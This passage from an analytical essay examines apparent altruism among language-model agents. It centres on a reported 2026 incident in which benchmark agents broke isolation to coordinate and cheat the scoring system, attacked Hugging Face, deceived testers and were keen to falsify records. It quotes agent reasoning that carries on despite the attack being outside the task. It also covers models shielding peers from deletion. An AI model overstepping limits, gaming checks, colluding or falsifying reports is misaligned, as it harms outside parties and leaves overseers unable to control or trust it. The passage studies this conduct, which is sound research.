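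These results resemble Hamilton's rule, which relates cost, benefit and relatedness, but nobody selected the models for how many copies their relatives left. The effect of distress is more informative, because we would expect an agent that aims to help to do more when the need is greater. But expressions of distress are also among the most common cues for kindness in human writing. Cassel and colleagues, who worked in a programme run by Claude's developer, say that they measured only apparent regard and can't easily establish that concern for the recipient caused the behaviour.

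### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of coordination among language-model agents occurred outside any cooperation experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of computer-security skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the records with OpenAI's permission and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

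Many of the tasks were impossible by the permitted route. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets have this flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and used the message board to work on this together. According to Ryan Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents had a universal cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

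The agents divided the work. Some assigned jobs to others, and they developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only one agent should write to that location. It announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The first agent later returned and thanked it. Coordination sometimes failed, as when agents overwrote each other's work or allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

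Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) described these agents as sacrificing themselves. That description has a better basis than *Discover*'s description of robots as heroic, since METR saw a number of cases in which the experiment crashed or ended the agent's run. But many volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budget, and several volunteers had written that they were already disqualified. One that still had a very large budget wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which had invented one of the experiments, cancelled its own attempt after estimating that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

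In terms of the warning game, these agents often helped when the cost c was close to zero. A small weight on others' success would explain that. Agents should also need little persuasion to help when c is so low, yet recruiters sometimes applied considerable pressure, which suggests that the volunteers were not simply eager to help.

The incident fits some definitions of cooperation better than others. Engineers require the group to do better than it would without the mechanism, and METR judges that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached. But the agents never found a general way past the scoring system, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted them. Biologists would require that training favoured collaboration partly because it benefited others. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators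 that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not examine whether this explained the incident.

Bratman's account requires participants to have plans that mesh and to be ready to support each other. The team with the missing file comes close to meeting these conditions. Its members told each other their plans, adjusted to them and filled in for one another, none of which the robots could do. Whether they shared an intention depends on whether their written plans were intentions or only text that happened to guide their actions. A shared intention is also more plausible for a small team than for all 700 attackers, many of whom joined an existing line of work without much deliberation. The recruiters' pressure would matter on Salomone-Sehr's account, which doesn't count an activity as cooperation if one participant undermines another's agency.

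None of these accounts requires cooperation to be good for outsiders. The agents helped each other break into another company's systems and deceive the people testing them. A search of the agents' reasoning found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some agents did limit their own actions. One vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that proposed it complied. Far more often, agents noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

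Cassel and colleagues cite the incident as an example of how concern for other models could make misaligned agents more likely to cooperate, though they add that it is unclear whether such concern drove the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader commenting on the essay proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and communication was useful for that.

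METR's investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack at its busiest hour. Each agent could have more than one reason. The model labelled 97 agents as interested in the scoring system, 25 as following a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help peers, empower the group or reciprocate. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying.

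### Instruction, imitation and aims

An agent may appear altruistic because someone told it to help, because it imitates helpful people in the text it learned from, or because training gave it an aim to help. All three explanations have some support.

Instructions affect how language-model agents work together, but telling agents to help is neither enough to produce help nor always necessary. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, all eight models completed more tasks when the prompt included explicit directions, although this may be due more to better requests and faster submissions than to more sharing. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents may have treated requests on the message board as instructions. But o3 performed poorly despite being instructed to cooperate, and models in Potter and Song's study protected others without being told to.

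Imitation could explain why agents help without being asked. According to *New research reveals AI models refuse to kill each other*, a report on the website Techstrong, Potter and Song think it likely that the models absorbed ideas about survival and loyalty from human text. Imitation may explain selfish behaviour just as well. In Yadav and colleagues' experiment, which had no market, o3 used trading terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining chips" 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with about once for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining budget. The agent has no body, so at least that part of its reasoning came from people.

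An agent could acquire a real aim by copying others, so showing that a behaviour began as imitation doesn't rule out an aim. Imitation would explain the behaviour in place of an aim only if it explained how the agent chooses its actions now, for instance if the agent did whatever usually happens next in similar stories, regardless of whether doing so helped.

An agent may help others as a means to completing its own task, in which case its aim isn't altruistic. This doesn't easily explain the agents that arranged for information to reach others after their own runs had ended, when they could no longer use it themselves. One of them noted that it would not benefit and called the act altruistic. But if its developers had trained it to habitually contribute to any group it worked with, that habit could have led to the same result.

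Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the situation at a time.

| Change | If the agent follows instructions | If it imitates familiar scenes | If it aims to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every request to help | Help stops | Help continues where the scene suggests it | Help continues |
| Describe the same needs and consequences in unfamiliar terms | Little change while the instruction remains | Help declines | Little change |
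| Make the usual kind of help useless and an unusual action useful | It does what the instruction names | It performs the usual action | It switches to the useful action |

Existing results cover only parts of this table. Gemini 3 Flash protected the other model more when that model was described as an ally, although the deletion it faced was the same. This fits imitation well, but it also fits real concern, since people who care about others still favour their friends. The bonus in Yadav and colleagues' experiment is evidence against o3 having a strong aim to help, because such an aim would have been reason enough to share without payment. The research still lacks a test that makes the conventional act of kindness useless, as the tests of a warning did for the robots.

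Language-model agents often write out their reasons before acting, which may offer a quick way to identify their motives. Yadav and colleagues examined 8,807 such passages and found explicit plans to withhold or bargain in 39.3 per cent of o3's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. This matches the difference in how much the models shared. However, the researchers acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may rationalise a choice rather than determine it. The reasoning also failed to predict the performance of GPT-4.1-mini, which hardly ever wrote about withholding but did worst of all because it was bad at the tasks themselves.

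The reasoning in the Hugging Face incident may be somewhat more candid than a public statement. METR points out that OpenAI tries to avoid training on it, and that the agents, although keen to falsify records of their actions, showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. Even so, an agent that describes its act as altruistic, with seeming sincerity, could be repeating a stock phrase. Stated reasons are more convincing if they predict what the agent does when the situation changes. Researchers could also edit the reasoning before the agent acts. If they replaced "this will help the others" with something irrelevant and the agent still acted the same way, the original sentence probably had little effect on its conduct.

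Evidence from training would be better still. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Developers could train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they were rewarded for collaborating, and then test both with partners whose success does not benefit them. This comparison is hard to make for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because about 95 per cent of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident, and the investigators had no opportunity to question it.
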